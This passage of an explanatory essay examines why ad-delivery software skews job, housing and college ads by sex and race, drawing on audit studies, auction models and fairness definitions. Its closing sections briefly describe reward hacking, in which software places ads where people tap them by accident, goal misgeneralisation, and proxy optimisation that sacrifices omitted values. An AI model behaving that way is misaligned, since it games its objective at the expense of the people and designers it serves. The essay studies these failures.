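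The experiment rules out people's reactions to the new ad as the cause of the skew, but their reactions to earlier ads may still contribute. Software that links a picture of weights to men presumably learned the link from how people responded to those earlier ads.

### The people in the picture

Many job ads show a worker, and which worker is shown also affects who sees the ad. In *Measurement and Analysis of Implied Identity in Ad Delivery Optimization*, Kaplan, Gerzon and colleagues (2022) bought 100 stock photos of people, divided evenly by age group, sex and race (Black or white). They ran the same ad for a guide to careers in project management with each photo. They inferred the audience's race from matched lists of voters in Florida and North Carolina, improving on the earlier North Carolina method.

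Ads with photos of Black people reached an audience that was 73.8% Black, compared with 56.3% for photos of white people. Ads with photos of children reached more women than ads with photos of any other age group did. Ads with photos of teenage girls reached an audience that was 56.6% men, and men over 55 saw a disproportionate number of ads showing younger women. The press had already reported that when Musical.ly, the app that became TikTok, advertised in the United States with pictures of young women, Facebook showed the ads disproportionately to middle-aged men.

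Stock photos also differ in clothes, lighting and background, any of which might affect delivery. The researchers therefore generated artificial faces with StyleGAN 2, a program that makes realistic portraits. They started with five faces and made 20 versions of each, changing age, sex and race while keeping the rest as constant as they could. Changing a face from male to female still tended to give it a broader smile. The audience was 81% Black for ads with Black adult faces and 50% Black for ads with white adult faces.

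Kaplan and colleagues then added these faces to pictures for the eleven occupations in the 2019 study. On average, the share of Black users in the audience was about 10 percentage points higher when the picture showed a Black face than when it showed a white one. The audience for a lumber work ad was 55% Black when the ad showed a Black man and 28% Black when it showed a white man. An employer who always uses photos of white workers may therefore reach fewer Black users without knowing it. Showing a woman instead of a man did not measurably change the share of women in the audience.

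People could see these pictures for a full day, so their responses may account for some of the differences. The job ads ran in May 2022, before Meta began correcting the delivery of American job ads.

### How the auction magnifies small differences

The delivery gaps in these experiments are often much larger than any likely gap in people's interest. The auction helps explain this because it gives the whole impression to one ad, however narrowly that ad wins. A simple model shows how large this effect can be.

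Suppose the warehouse company bids $2 a click, and two groups of equal size, A and B, spend the same amount of time on Facebook. The software predicts that 3% of showings to group A will lead to a click, and 2% of showings to group B. Ignoring the quality score, the ad is worth 6 cents for someone in group A and 4 cents for someone in group B. Suppose also that the best rival ad is worth anything between 3 and 7 cents, with every value equally likely. The chance that the warehouse ad wins is then:

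chance of winning = (ad's value − lowest rival value) / (highest rival value − lowest rival value)

This is (6 − 3) / (7 − 3), or 75%, for group A and (4 − 3) / (7 − 3), or 25%, for group B. The software rated group A as 1.5 times as likely to click as group B, but group A saw the ad three times as often.

The lowest rival value magnifies the gap. An ad worth less than 3 cents never wins, so its chance of winning depends on how far its value exceeds 3 cents, and that amount is three times as large for group A as for group B. If rivals' values ranged from zero to 8 cents, the chances would be 75% and 50%, and the gap in delivery would match the gap in prediction. If the prediction for group B fell to 1.5%, the ad would be worth 3 cents there and nobody in group B would see it, even though they would still be half as likely to click as people in group A.

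The same model can produce a skew even when its predictions for both groups are identical. Suppose the software predicts that 2.5% of showings will lead to a click in each group, so the ad is worth 5 cents in both. Competing ads for group A are still worth 3 to 7 cents, but those for group B are worth 4 to 8 cents because other advertisers want that group more.

| Situation | Ad's value, A and B | Rivals' values, A and B | Auctions won, A and B | Group A's share of audience |
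|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different predictions | 6¢ and 4¢ | 3–7¢ and 3–7¢ | 75% and 25% | 75% |
| Different competition | 5¢ and 5¢ | 3–7¢ and 4–8¢ | 50% and 25% | 67% |
| Different competition, bid doubled to $4 | 10¢ and 10¢ | 3–7¢ and 4–8¢ | 100% and 100% | 50% |

Doubling the bid removes the skew because the ad beats every rival in both groups. This matches the budget experiment, in which campaigns with larger budgets reached more women. The higher bid also raises the average price of an impression, from about 4.2 cents to 5.5 cents if the winner pays just enough to match the runner-up. A fixed budget then buys about a quarter fewer impressions.

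Doubling the bid would also remove the skew that comes from different predictions, since the ad would then be worth 12 and 8 cents against rivals worth at most 7. In real auctions, the value of rival ads has no such fixed maximum, and an employer with a limited budget can't win every auction. Raising the bid only for the group that the ad is missing might cost less. Lambrecht and Tucker tried this by running separate campaigns for men and women, but Facebook rejected the ad because its rules did not let employment ads exclude either sex.

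### Learning from early responses

At first, the software bases its prediction about a new ad on little direct evidence. It revises the prediction as people respond, and responses come in faster from a large group than from a small one.

In *Apparent algorithmic discrimination and real-time algorithmic learning in digital search advertising*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2024) tested the effect of this on Google. They bought search ads, which appear when someone searches for a phrase the advertiser has chosen. Each of their 865 campaigns targeted one full name, which combined a first name from Sweeney's study with a common surname. Every campaign ran the same ad about federal government jobs for six weeks in 2019.

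Few people clicked on the ad. Whenever Google had enough data to give the ad a quality score for a name, the score was low, and Google then usually stopped showing the ad for that name. After the six weeks, 22% of the campaigns for Black-identifying names could still appear, compared with 11% for white-identifying names.

The number of searches explained the difference. People searched for the white-identifying names much more often, so the average campaign for those names had 88 impressions, against 13 for the Black-identifying names. Google had therefore worked out a quality score for 95% of the white-name campaigns but only 74% of the Black-name ones. When Lambrecht and Tucker compared names with similar numbers of searches, the difference disappeared. Click rates were almost the same, at 0.53% and 0.56%, so clicks did not explain the difference, and rivals' bids explained only part of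 it.

For example, one group might have 300 Black people and another 3,000 white people. If the software has to show a bad ad to 100 people in each group before dropping it, the ad reaches a third of the smaller group but only about 3% of the larger one.

This is another possible explanation for the arrest ads Sweeney studied. Google may have kept showing them longer beside rarer names because it had less evidence that people disliked the ads. Lambrecht and Tucker accept that other causes, including the advertiser's choices, may have contributed.

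Slow learning can also harm the larger group. In a second test, the groups with the most searches were the first to lose a useful ad, which led to official information about employment law and appeared beside searches about religious discrimination. After one day, Google had given the ad a low quality score for searches about Jewish and Muslim people, based on 18 and 20 impressions. It could still appear beside searches about most other faiths, which had produced two impressions or fewer.

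Both tests concern the words people typed into a search engine, not the race or religion of the people who saw the ad. The result may not carry over to job ads on Facebook, but the auction model suggests how it could. Suppose the software starts by underestimating group B's click rate at, say, 1.5%. The warehouse ad is then worth 3 cents, loses every auction for group B, and never gets the clicks that would correct the estimate.

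A platform can avoid this problem by deliberately showing each new ad to a few people in every group. A very large model can also use what it has learned from similar ads to make a better first guess about who will click. But if few women clicked on earlier warehouse ads because few women saw them, the model may underestimate women's interest in the new ad too.

### How much each cause matters today

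In the 2019 experiments, raising the budget from $1 to $50 a day changed men's share of the audience by about 10 percentage points, while the bodybuilding and cosmetics ads differed by more than 65 points. For ads that strongly suggest one sex, predictions about content probably mattered far more than competition. For an ad like the one for STEM careers, which appealed to both sexes, competition may have caused most of the skew.

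It is hard to be more exact, partly because researchers test with paired ads. Both ads in a pair face the same competition, so comparing them can't show how much competition adds to the skew. The causes also overlap. A rival ad's total value includes its own estimated action rate, so women may be expensive to reach partly because Facebook predicts that they will respond to other companies' ads.

Most of the evidence about Facebook predates its current models. Outsiders see only the final audience, so they can't tell whether Andromeda's first cut or the later ranking kept an ad from a group. Automation has added another possible cause of skew, because many advertisers let Meta decide whether an ad runs on Facebook or Instagram, and *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (2025) points out that the two reach systematically different audiences. In the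 United States, Meta also corrects the delivery of job, housing and credit ads, which hides some of the skew from earlier steps.

Skew still occurs, as *Into the Unknown* found in a state government's Google search campaign for people starting businesses, which ran from April to November 2024. The agency wanted to reach men and women equally, but the ads went disproportionately to users whom Google had labelled male. The paper lists competition, predicted relevance and differences in how often groups engage with ads among the core causes of skew.

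Meta could estimate how much each cause contributes to the skew by replaying past auctions, first with equal predictions for men and women and then with equal competition from other advertisers to reach them. Outside researchers can't do this because they don't have the bids or the predictions.

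## Does the skew just follow who is qualified or interested?

A platform could accept all of this evidence and still deny that anything is wrong, because truck drivers are mostly men and trained nurses are mostly women. Software that targets the most likely applicants will therefore deliver ads for these jobs unevenly to men and women, even if all its predictions are right.

### The case for uneven delivery

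When the warehouse ad goes to someone who can't do the work or doesn't want it, the company wastes part of its budget, and the ad takes the place of one the person might have liked. Even *Into the Unknown*, a paper about reducing skew, accepts much of this. It calls skew an expected feature of advertising platforms and notes that relevance predictions also protect users from spam.

On this view, if a platform showed every job ad to men and women equally, employers would get fewer applicants for their money, women would scroll past more truck-driving ads, and men who want to drive trucks would see fewer of them. A Facebook spokesman made much the same argument to The Intercept (2021), as did the company in its reply to Global Witness.

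The argument that skew follows qualifications or interest doesn't explain every case. Women clicked on Lambrecht and Tucker's ad for science careers more often than men did, and still saw it less. But the argument should be taken seriously for ads like the lumber one, where predictions about content probably caused most of the skew. It also combines a claim about qualifications with one about interests, and outsiders have found the first much easier to test.

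### Jobs with the same requirements

Outsiders don't know which Facebook users are qualified for a job. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, addressed this problem by advertising jobs in pairs. The two jobs in each pair required similar skills, but the employers' workforces had different proportions of men and women.

One pair of ads was for delivery drivers at Domino's, the pizza chain, and Instacart, which delivers groceries. If fewer women than men in the audience are able to drive for a living, that would lower women's share of both ads' viewers equally. So if Facebook's software selects people only by their qualifications, the two ads should reach the same mix of men and women.

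The researchers ran three such pairs on Facebook and LinkedIn in February 2021. They linked the ads to real vacancies, kept the words and pictures neutral, and asked both platforms to find likely applicants. They budgeted $50 for each ad and repeated every test on three audiences drawn from North Carolina's voter records, with roughly equal numbers of men and women. LinkedIn doesn't report the sex of the people who see an ad, so the researchers inferred it from location, as Ali and colleagues had done for race.

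| Job | Employer | Women in the workforce | Men's share of impressions on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's | 2% | 51% |
| Delivery driver | Instacart | over 50% | 46% |
| Software engineer | Nvidia | 19% | 47% |
| Software engineer | Netflix | 35% | 47% |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive | 18% | 48% |
| Sales associate | Reeds Jewelers | 62% | 54% |

The LinkedIn percentages are calculated from the counts for one of the three audiences. The workforce figures are rough. The Domino's figure comes from a British pay report, and those for the car dealer and the jeweller are American industry averages. But the comparison depends only on which employer in each pair has more women.

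On Facebook, all nine runs were skewed in the same direction as the existing workforces. MIT Technology Review reported that the Domino's ad went to more men than women, while the Instacart ad went to more women than men. The z-scores for the sales jobs were 11 or more, and chance alone would exceed the threshold of 1.96 in one test in 20. The researchers counted impressions rather than people, which inflates the scores, but repeat views could raise a z-score from 2 to 11 only if each person saw the ad about 30 times in a day.

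On LinkedIn, eight of the nine runs showed no significant difference. The other run, for the sales jobs, only just passed the significance threshold and skewed in the opposite direction from the one expected. Nine tests at that threshold have a 37% chance of producing at least one false alarm, so this result may be due to chance. According to DW's *Study unveils gender bias in Facebook job ads* (2021), LinkedIn said the findings matched its internal review.

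The LinkedIn test could have missed a modest skew, though one as large as the gap between the lumber and supermarket ads would have been obvious. LinkedIn hides the location of an ad's viewers in counties where the ad reached only one or two people, which left the researchers with about 300 to 500 impressions of known sex for each ad in the table. With so few impressions, a gap of less than about 6 to 8 percentage points would not stand out from chance. LinkedIn also ranks ads by predicted engagement, so it is unclear why its results differ. One possibility is that it has people's work histories and depends less on clues that happen to go with sex.

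The researchers could also have contributed to the skew by asking Facebook to find likely applicants. They therefore ran the Facebook ads again, asking only that as many people as possible see them. The gaps narrowed for all three kinds of job but were still significant in seven of the nine runs. This suggests that an employer's choice of goal can make the skew worse but doesn't fully account for it.

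The pairs are not perfectly matched. An engineer who would suit Nvidia, which designs chips, may not suit Netflix, and selling cars takes different knowledge from selling rings. Qualifications can't easily explain the result for the delivery jobs, which are the most closely matched pair, but they may explain part of the skew in ads for nurses, who need a licence.

The study can't rule out a difference in interest between men and women. Women might prefer Instacart's hours, for example, or men might have clicked on more Domino's ads in the past. Korolova, one of the researchers, acknowledged in The Intercept that past clicks could be the cause. But she argued that Facebook would then be overruling an advertiser's request for a broad audience in a way that suits Facebook's own business.

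### Colleges that admit most applicants

The same researchers later applied this design to race. In *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) paired ads for for-profit colleges with ads for public ones. Black students make up 25% of students at American for-profit colleges and 14% at public colleges, and the researchers chose colleges where the difference was much larger.

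| For-profit college | Black students | Public college | Black students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strayer University | 79% | Colorado State University | 7% |
| American InterContinental University | 29% | Fort Hays State University | 2% |
| Monroe College | 42% | Arizona State University | 7% |

All six colleges offer online, part-time degrees, so distance should matter little. Qualifications should matter little too, since Strayer admits everyone who applies, Colorado State admits 98%, and Monroe, the most selective, admits about half.

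The ads ran on Meta's platforms between April 2023 and April 2024. Meta's correction for job, housing and credit ads doesn't cover education, so these results show uncorrected delivery more recently than the 2019 job ads do. The researchers again used lists of Black and white voters in North Carolina, and swapped the regions to cancel out the effect of location. Their first set of ads showed a campus or a logo, under a headline that differed only in the college's name.

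In all six runs, the for-profit college's ad reached a larger share of Black users than the public college's ad, and the difference was significant in five. The gap between Strayer and Colorado State was 7 percentage points in one run. The researchers then switched to pictures from the colleges' own advertising, which more often showed Black students for the for-profit colleges and white students for the public ones. With these pictures, the gap for that pair rose to 11 points in one run, and the skew became significant for all three pairs.

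Imana and colleagues also ran ads for DeVry, Grand Canyon and Keiser, three private universities that had faced legal scrutiny over their marketing or recruitment. In one run, the audience for DeVry's ad was 52% Black, compared with 44% for Colorado State's ad. The pattern was the same for the other two universities, although one of the three differences was not statistically significant.

These gaps are far smaller than the one between the lumber and taxi ads in 2019. Here, though, the group that sees more of an ad may be the one that loses out, because students at for-profit colleges default on their loans more often and earn less than comparable students elsewhere.

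Black users may have been more interested in Strayer because they knew the name or knew people who had studied there. The researchers acknowledge this possibility and tried to limit its effect by advertising to people in a state with no particular connection to the colleges. But any such familiarity would partly reflect past recruiting, which for-profit colleges have long aimed disproportionately at racial minorities. If Black users click on a Strayer ad more often because similar colleges have advertised to them for years, Meta's software is treating the effects of that advertising as evidence of what people want.

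### What a click reveals about interest

If Meta's software predicts that women are less likely than men to click on the warehouse ad, the prediction may be wrong, perhaps because the software has rarely shown such ads to women. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, describes the same problem in hiring, where software learns only about the skills of the candidates it selected. If the prediction is wrong, the platforms' defence fails even if clicks are the right measure, because the employer is missing clicks it could have had. Better predictions would help, and Meta has strong commercial reasons to want them.

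The prediction may also be right about clicks, but clicks are a poor guide to what people want. Someone scrolling on a phone decides in a moment whether to stop at an ad. A woman might scroll past a picture of a man on a forklift because warehouse work has never seemed meant for people like her, even though she would have applied after reading about the pay and hours.

The prediction may also be right and reflect a settled preference. A woman who once worked in a warehouse and didn't like it has good reason to ignore the ad, and showing it to her again doesn't help her. The defence that the skew follows interest is strongest in cases like hers. But Meta records the same thing whether a woman ignored the ad out of habit or because she had thought about the job and rejected it.

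Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, tested whether hurried choices are more biased than careful ones. They asked 981 Americans to pick four films from a list of 42. Each film came with a recommendation from a stranger whose name suggested a race and sex. The researchers assigned the names at random, so the films could not explain any preference for some names over others. Some participants had five minutes and a clock that counted down in milliseconds, while the others had 15 minutes and were told this was plenty.

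Hurried participants were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender's name suggested someone of their own group. The difference was 1.4 points for unhurried participants and only weakly significant. The researchers then trained ranking software on each set of choices. Software trained on the hurried choices ranked films recommended by the user's own group 2.7 places higher than other films, compared with about one place higher for software trained on the unhurried choices.

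A second experiment, with 753 white men, gave weaker support. The participants showed no significant favouritism whether they were hurried or not, but software trained on their choices favoured their own group by 3.3 places in the hurried condition and 1.9 in the unhurried one. Ranking can turn a tiny difference in predicted choices into a difference of several places, much as an ad auction gives the whole impression to an ad that wins only narrowly.

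Agan and colleagues also looked for this effect on Facebook by interviewing 662 American users, who shared their screens and rated how much they wanted to see each of their friends' posts among the first 60 in their News Feed. Facebook ranked posts by friends of the user's own race 1.19 places higher than posts by other friends that the user wanted to see just as much. The users' ratings showed no significant preference for friends of the same race. Among 200 users in India, where the researchers compared Hindus and Muslims, the difference was 1.11 places.

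The researchers found no such bias in People You May Know, the feature that suggests new friends. In a separate survey, users said they thought harder about whom to add as a friend than about which posts to respond to. This fits the idea that software picks up more bias from quick behaviour, although the two features differ in other ways too. Participants might have hidden a preference for their own race, but none of the 50 the researchers asked had guessed the study was about race.

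None of this research was about job ads. But people see ads while scrolling the same feed, so their clicks on ads are probably just as hurried. Some of the difference between men's and women's clicks on job ads may therefore come from habit, but nobody has measured how much.

### Why a perfect predictor would still skew

More accurate software can correct a skew caused by mistakes, but not one caused by a real difference in click rates. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women are eligible to see the warehouse ad, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women would click on it. The company can afford to show the ad to 100 people, once each, and no other advertiser is bidding.

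| What the software knows | Men who see the ad | Women who see the ad | Clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it picks at random | 50 | 50 | 5 |
| Each group's exact click rate | 100 | 0 | 6 |
| Exactly who will click | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Exactly who will click, with equal numbers required | 50 | 50 | 90 |

If the software's only data is that men click on a job ad 6% of the time and women 4%, it gets the most clicks by showing the ad only to men. Both figures are correct, but compared with an even split, using them this way gains the employer one click per 100 showings and keeps every woman from seeing the ad.

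Knowing more about individuals greatly reduces the skew. When the software can predict exactly who will click, the share of men in the audience falls from 100% to 60%. Lowering it further would lose clicks, because 60% of the people who would click are men. An even split between men and women would lose ten clicks. *Into the Unknown*, drawing on work by Baumann and colleagues, also makes the point that equal delivery reduces performance even when the predictions are perfect.

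Real software falls between these cases. It has much more data about each person than their sex, but it can't predict exactly who will click, and the auction can magnify small differences in its estimates.

The figures in the table would be the same if the click rates reflected habit. Suppose 60 women would be glad to have the warehouse job, as many as the men, but 20 of them would scroll past the ad without reading it. Only 40 women would click, as before. Software that predicted clicks perfectly would leave out the other 20, and a measure of its accuracy based on clicks would show no error.

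### Skews that interest would justify

If platforms could measure what people really want, some skew would remain and would be hard to object to. Kim, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Preference-Informed Fairness*, set out when this would be so. They start from an older rule, known as individual fairness, which requires a system to treat similar people similarly:

D(π(i), π(j)) ≤ d(i, j)

Here π(i) and π(j) are the outcomes that two people, i and j, receive from the system, or their chances of receiving each possible outcome. D measures how differently the system treats them, and d measures how much they differ in ways that matter for the decision. If two people are equally qualified, d is zero and the system must treat them identically.

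A rule that equally qualified people must get the same chances can be too strict. Kim and colleagues imagine a careers fair with three equally qualified students and three employers, where each student prefers a different employer. The rule requires all three students to have the same chance of an interview with each employer, so it forbids the obvious solution of giving each student an interview with their favourite.

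The researchers therefore allow unequal treatment when the person concerned prefers it. Whenever i's treatment differs from j's by more than the older rule permits, there must be some alternative p that would have satisfied the rule, and i must like what they actually got at least as much:

D(p, π(j)) ≤ d(i, j), and i likes π(i) at least as much as p

Suppose two neighbours are equally able to do a warehouse job, and one sees the warehouse ad while the other sees an ad for a bakery job. The result is fair under this rule if the second neighbour prefers the bakery ad. If a platform respected everyone's preferences in this way and 70% of the warehouse ad's audience were still men, insisting on equal numbers of men and women would only give some people ads they wanted less.

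Showing an ad to equal numbers of men and women doesn't guarantee fair treatment either. *Envy-Free Classification* (2018) argues that an outcome can satisfy equality between groups and still be "patently unfair to individuals". For instance, a platform could show the warehouse ad to as many women as men, but pick women who have no use for it and miss those who want the job.

A skew that follows real qualifications would also remain. An ad for registered nurses should go mainly to people with a nursing licence, most of whom are women, but a licensed man should be as likely to see it as a licensed woman.

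In each case, a fact about the individual justifies the skew, such as her licence or her own preference for the bakery. Platforms mostly have clicks as evidence of such facts. Agan and colleagues suggest asking a sample of users what they want to see, finding the kinds of content where clicks are misleading, and adjusting the rankings accordingly. They also suggest comparing users' quick actions with slower ones. For a job ad, a completed application takes more thought than a click, though there are far fewer applications to learn from.

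Nobody outside the platforms can say how much of the present skew would remain after such a change. Imana and colleagues noted in 2021 that they could not check job ads against the standard Kim and colleagues proposed, because they had no access to users' data.

### The woman who would have applied

In the example above, 40 women would have clicked on the warehouse ad, but none of them saw it when the software had only the click rates for each group. Women's lower average interest in warehouse work is no reason to leave out these women, who are interested.

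Ad-delivery software also uses a person's own history, but when that history is thin, it has to rely on what similar people did. DW quoted Korolova as saying that "Facebook has decided on behalf of the user whether they are likely to engage." The article also quotes the study as saying that a group's past lack of interest doesn't mean its members shouldn't have the opportunity, especially for jobs. That applies, for example, to a man who would like to work in child care.

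The warehouse company's budget covers only 15,000 of the 300,000 eligible adults, so the platform has to leave most people out, and nobody is entitled to see this ad. But a woman who wants the job can reasonably expect the same chance of seeing the ad as a man who wants it just as much. Imana and colleagues describe a similar standard, equality of opportunity, under which equally qualified people from different groups see a job ad at equal rates.

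The share of men in the audience doesn't show whether a platform meets that standard. Suppose 60 men and 40 women want the warehouse job, and all of them would click on the ad. Software that predicted clicks perfectly would show it to all 100, so the audience would be 60% men, and the men and women who wanted the job would have had an equal chance of seeing the ad. If 20 more women wanted the job but scrolled past such ads out of habit, the software wouldn't show them the ad. The audience would still be 60% men, but only two-thirds of the women who wanted the job would have seen the ad, compared with all of the men.

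## Why does an objective that suits shoe ads fail for job ads?

When ad-delivery software shows a warehouse job mainly to men because men click on the ad slightly more often, it is doing what the platform designed it to do, which is to get clicks. The fault lies in that objective, which works well enough for shoe ads but not for job ads. Objective misfit is a convenient name for this kind of failure, in which a system correctly pursues its stated objective, but the objective leaves out something that matters in the domain where people use the system.

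### The argument in four premises

1. Ad delivery ranks people by expected response and price.
2. With most consumer goods, people who don't see an ad lose little, so this ranking is close enough to what matters.
3. With jobs and homes, people who don't see an ad can lose a lot, and the objective doesn't count that loss.
4. Software that maximises an objective gives up anything the objective doesn't count whenever doing so raises the score.

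If all four are true, job and housing ads can reach skewed audiences even though nobody made a mistake or meant to discriminate.

The claim about ranking comes from the platforms' own documents. The auction formula also includes a quality score, but that score rates the ad and doesn't account for the people who don't see it.

Someone who misses an ad for running shoes can usually buy the same pair next week. But a warehouse vacancy closes once the company hires someone, and a flat goes to one tenant.

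The audits of Facebook did not follow anyone from an ad to a job, so it is harder to estimate how much people lose by missing a job ad. But the argument holds as long as that loss is much larger than the loss from missing a shoe ad, and clicks are a poor guide to who suffers it.

The earlier example of 1,000 men and 1,000 women illustrates the premise about maximising. The software left out every woman to gain one click, so the company's $2 bid for that click outweighed all the women's access to the ad. If women had clicked slightly more often than men, the software would have left out every man.

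### When clicks and access favour the same audience

A little notation shows when the click objective is good enough. Let S be any audience that the company can afford. The software chooses the S with the most expected clicks:

C(S) = sum of pᵢ over every person i in S

Here pᵢ is the predicted chance that person i will click. A fuller measure would also count access to the opportunity:

V(S) = C(S) + λA(S)

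A(S) measures how well an audience serves access, and λ is the number of clicks worth giving up for one more unit of it. Call the audience with the most clicks S*. It is also the best audience by the fuller measure exactly when, for every other affordable audience S:

C(S*) − C(S) ≥ λ[A(S) − A(S*)]

In words, no other audience gains more in access than it loses in clicks.

This condition holds if λ is close to zero, as it is for shoes, or if the budget is large enough to show everyone the ad. It can also hold if the people with the most to lose are the most likely to click. An ad for a specialist nursing post may be an example, since people without a licence are unlikely to click and couldn't take the job anyway.

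A simple measure of access to the warehouse ad is the gap between the percentage of men and the percentage of women who see it, where a smaller gap is better. An audience of 100 men gives 6 clicks and a gap of 10 percentage points. An audience of 50 men and 50 women gives 5 clicks and no gap. The all-male audience is best only if closing each point of the gap is worth no more than a tenth of a click, or 20 cents. Under the click objective, it is worth nothing. A limit of 20 cents might be reasonable for a shoe ad, but it's hard to defend for a job ad.

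Access can also matter at the level of individuals. Suppose one neighbour is out of work and has a predicted click rate of 1%, while another has a secure job and a predicted rate of 3%. If the company can reach only one of them, maximizing clicks means showing the ad to the neighbour with the job. Under the fuller measure, the ad goes to the neighbour who is out of work if seeing it is worth at least 4 cents more to that person than to the other.

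A poorly chosen measure of access can make the skew worse. If A(S) counted the people who saw the ad, and women cost more to reach, adding it to the objective could favour men even more strongly than clicks alone do, because the same budget reaches more men. People would also disagree about the right value of λ. Choosing the measure and its weight takes knowledge of the labour market and a view about fairness, which an objective written for shoe ads does not include.

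### What happens to the things an objective omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a general proof that optimisation sacrifices whatever the objective omits. In its model, a person cares about several features of the world but tells a robot about only some of them. The person always prefers more of each feature, but resources are limited, so past a certain point the robot can increase one feature only by reducing another.

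Their first theorem is that if the robot settles on a final state, every feature the person left out will be at its lowest possible level. The proof is that if one of those features were above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources for something in its objective, and score higher, so it would not have settled.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designer wants to maximize the sum of four scores, for advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the scores can't add up to more than 100, so the best possible sum is 20, with a score of 5 on each. A system that optimizes only revenue and engagement quality ends with about 7.1 on each of those and zero on the other two, for a sum of 14.1. If it starts from a poor position, it can raise the sum before it begins to do harm, so early improvement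 is weak evidence that the objective is a good one.

A second theorem gives conditions under which the total eventually falls below any level, however low. One condition is that an omitted feature can fall far enough to outweigh every gain.

Ad delivery fits some of these assumptions better than others. Showings are a limited resource, since each one goes to only one person. The first theorem matches the example in which no woman saw the ad. But the second theorem's unlimited losses don't apply here, because women's access to an ad can't fall below zero.

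In the model, optimising a fixed incomplete objective hard enough always ends badly, but that isn't quite true of ads. In the earlier example, the skew shrank when the software knew exactly who would click instead of only the two groups' averages. The theorem leaves out uncertainty about people, so it can't capture the benefit of knowing them better. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) places Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's work among proposals to limit how hard a system optimises. For job ads, weaker optimisation would help only if it didn't also make predictions cruder.

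Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that small gains on an incomplete objective make people better off if the system wastes nothing and the objective includes the features people currently care about most, relative to the resources each one uses. A click from a likely buyer is plausibly what matters most for a shoe ad, but when almost no women have seen a job ad, women's access may matter more than another click from a man.

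### A good record with shoes

A platform's years of success with an objective in one setting may be poor evidence that it will work in another. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) explains why with the example of an engineer, Alice, who writes an objective for a robot that has to reach a target. She expects grass and dirt paths, so she rewards the robot for arriving quickly and keeping off the grass. She doesn't mention lava because there is none where she tests the robot, so it may drive into lava when it later encounters some.

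They propose that the robot should treat Alice's objective as a clue to what she wants. They assume that designers tend to write objectives that work well in the setting they have in mind:

P(stated objective | true objective, original setting) ∝ exp(β × true value of the resulting behaviour in that setting)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β measures how good the designer is at writing objectives. The robot uses this rule to infer the possible true objectives from the stated one. An objective that penalises lava and one that ignores it produce the same behaviour where there is no lava, so Alice's instruction is not evidence that she doesn't mind lava.

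An ad system designed to maximize only clicks would pick nearly the same audiences for running shoes as one designed to promote both clicks and access. Even a billion shoe ads on Facebook should therefore not change the mind of someone who started out thinking the two aims equally plausible.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combined this inference with cautious planning, and in simulations their robot went around the lava. A follow-up, *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), has designers write a separate objective for each environment and then combines them. A platform could similarly define good delivery for jobs and for homes before its software ranks anyone. It has an advantage over the robot, which had no category for lava in the harder tests. Meta, for example, requires employers in the United States to declare that their ads are for jobs.

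In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) call reusing a tool without noticing that the social context has changed the "portability trap". They trace it partly to the training of computer scientists, who learn to value code that works anywhere. Machine learning encourages the habit because it sorts problems by the type of prediction. Predicting loan defaults, repeat crimes and bad hires all look like the same yes-or-no problem, and predicting a click on a job ad looks like predicting a click on a shoe ad. Meta's engineers count this kind of reuse as a strength of their ranking design.

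The consequences of an error can differ greatly between such problems. If software wrongly passes a job applicant at the first stage, the employer has a little extra work, but if it wrongly labels a defendant as dangerous, the person may stay in jail. Selbst and colleagues add that a tool may not even transfer well from one court district to another.

Their argument is conceptual and doesn't show that reusing an objective is usually harmful. An objective that works for shoe ads probably works for phone game ads too. Using it for job ads is risky because missing a job ad has different consequences for people than missing a shoe ad.

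### How objective misfit differs from related failures

Researchers have named several other ways a system can do well in one setting and badly in another. The ad examples in the table are invented, except the one for objective misfit.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example in ad delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Objective misfit | The objective omits something that matters in the new domain | The software correctly finds the likeliest clickers for a job ad, and few women see it |
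| Data shift | New cases differ statistically from the training data | A model trained on shoe ads misjudges who will click on a job ad |
| Goal misgeneralisation | The objective is right, but the system learns another goal that scored well in training | A model trained to equalise access to truck-driving jobs learns to favour women, and does so for child care jobs too |
| Reward hacking, in the everyday sense | The system finds an unintended way to score well | The software places ads where people tap them by accident |

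More data on job ads would fix a data shift but not an objective misfit. Selbst and colleagues make the related point that standard methods for adapting a model to a new domain treat a change of context as a change in the statistical relationship between inputs and outcomes. Neither the inputs nor the outcomes include the harm of missing an ad. Even if men and women clicked on job ads at exactly the same rates as on shoe ads, so that the data did not shift, not showing someone a job ad would still do more harm than not showing them a shoe ad.

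*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that learned the wrong goal from the right objective. The system earned points for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order, and it trained alongside an expert that knew the order. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the system skilfully followed the new partner and kept losing points. It had learned to follow its partner, although its designers rewarded only the correct order. When the researchers instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck, which they count as a loss of ability rather than a wrong goal.

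Nothing suggests that goal misgeneralisation happened with job ads. Platforms rewarded their models for predicting clicks, and the models learned to do so. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses the term goal misspecification for an objective that fails to capture what its designers want, and notes that a system can have both problems at once. Objective misfit is a kind of goal misspecification in which the gap between the objective and what the designers want becomes serious when the objective is applied to a new domain.

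It is less clear whether this skew counts as reward hacking. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes reward hacking as finding an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. Accidental taps fit that description well, because no employer wants them. But skew can come from the clicks of people who want the job, and the employer may be happy with every one of those clicks.

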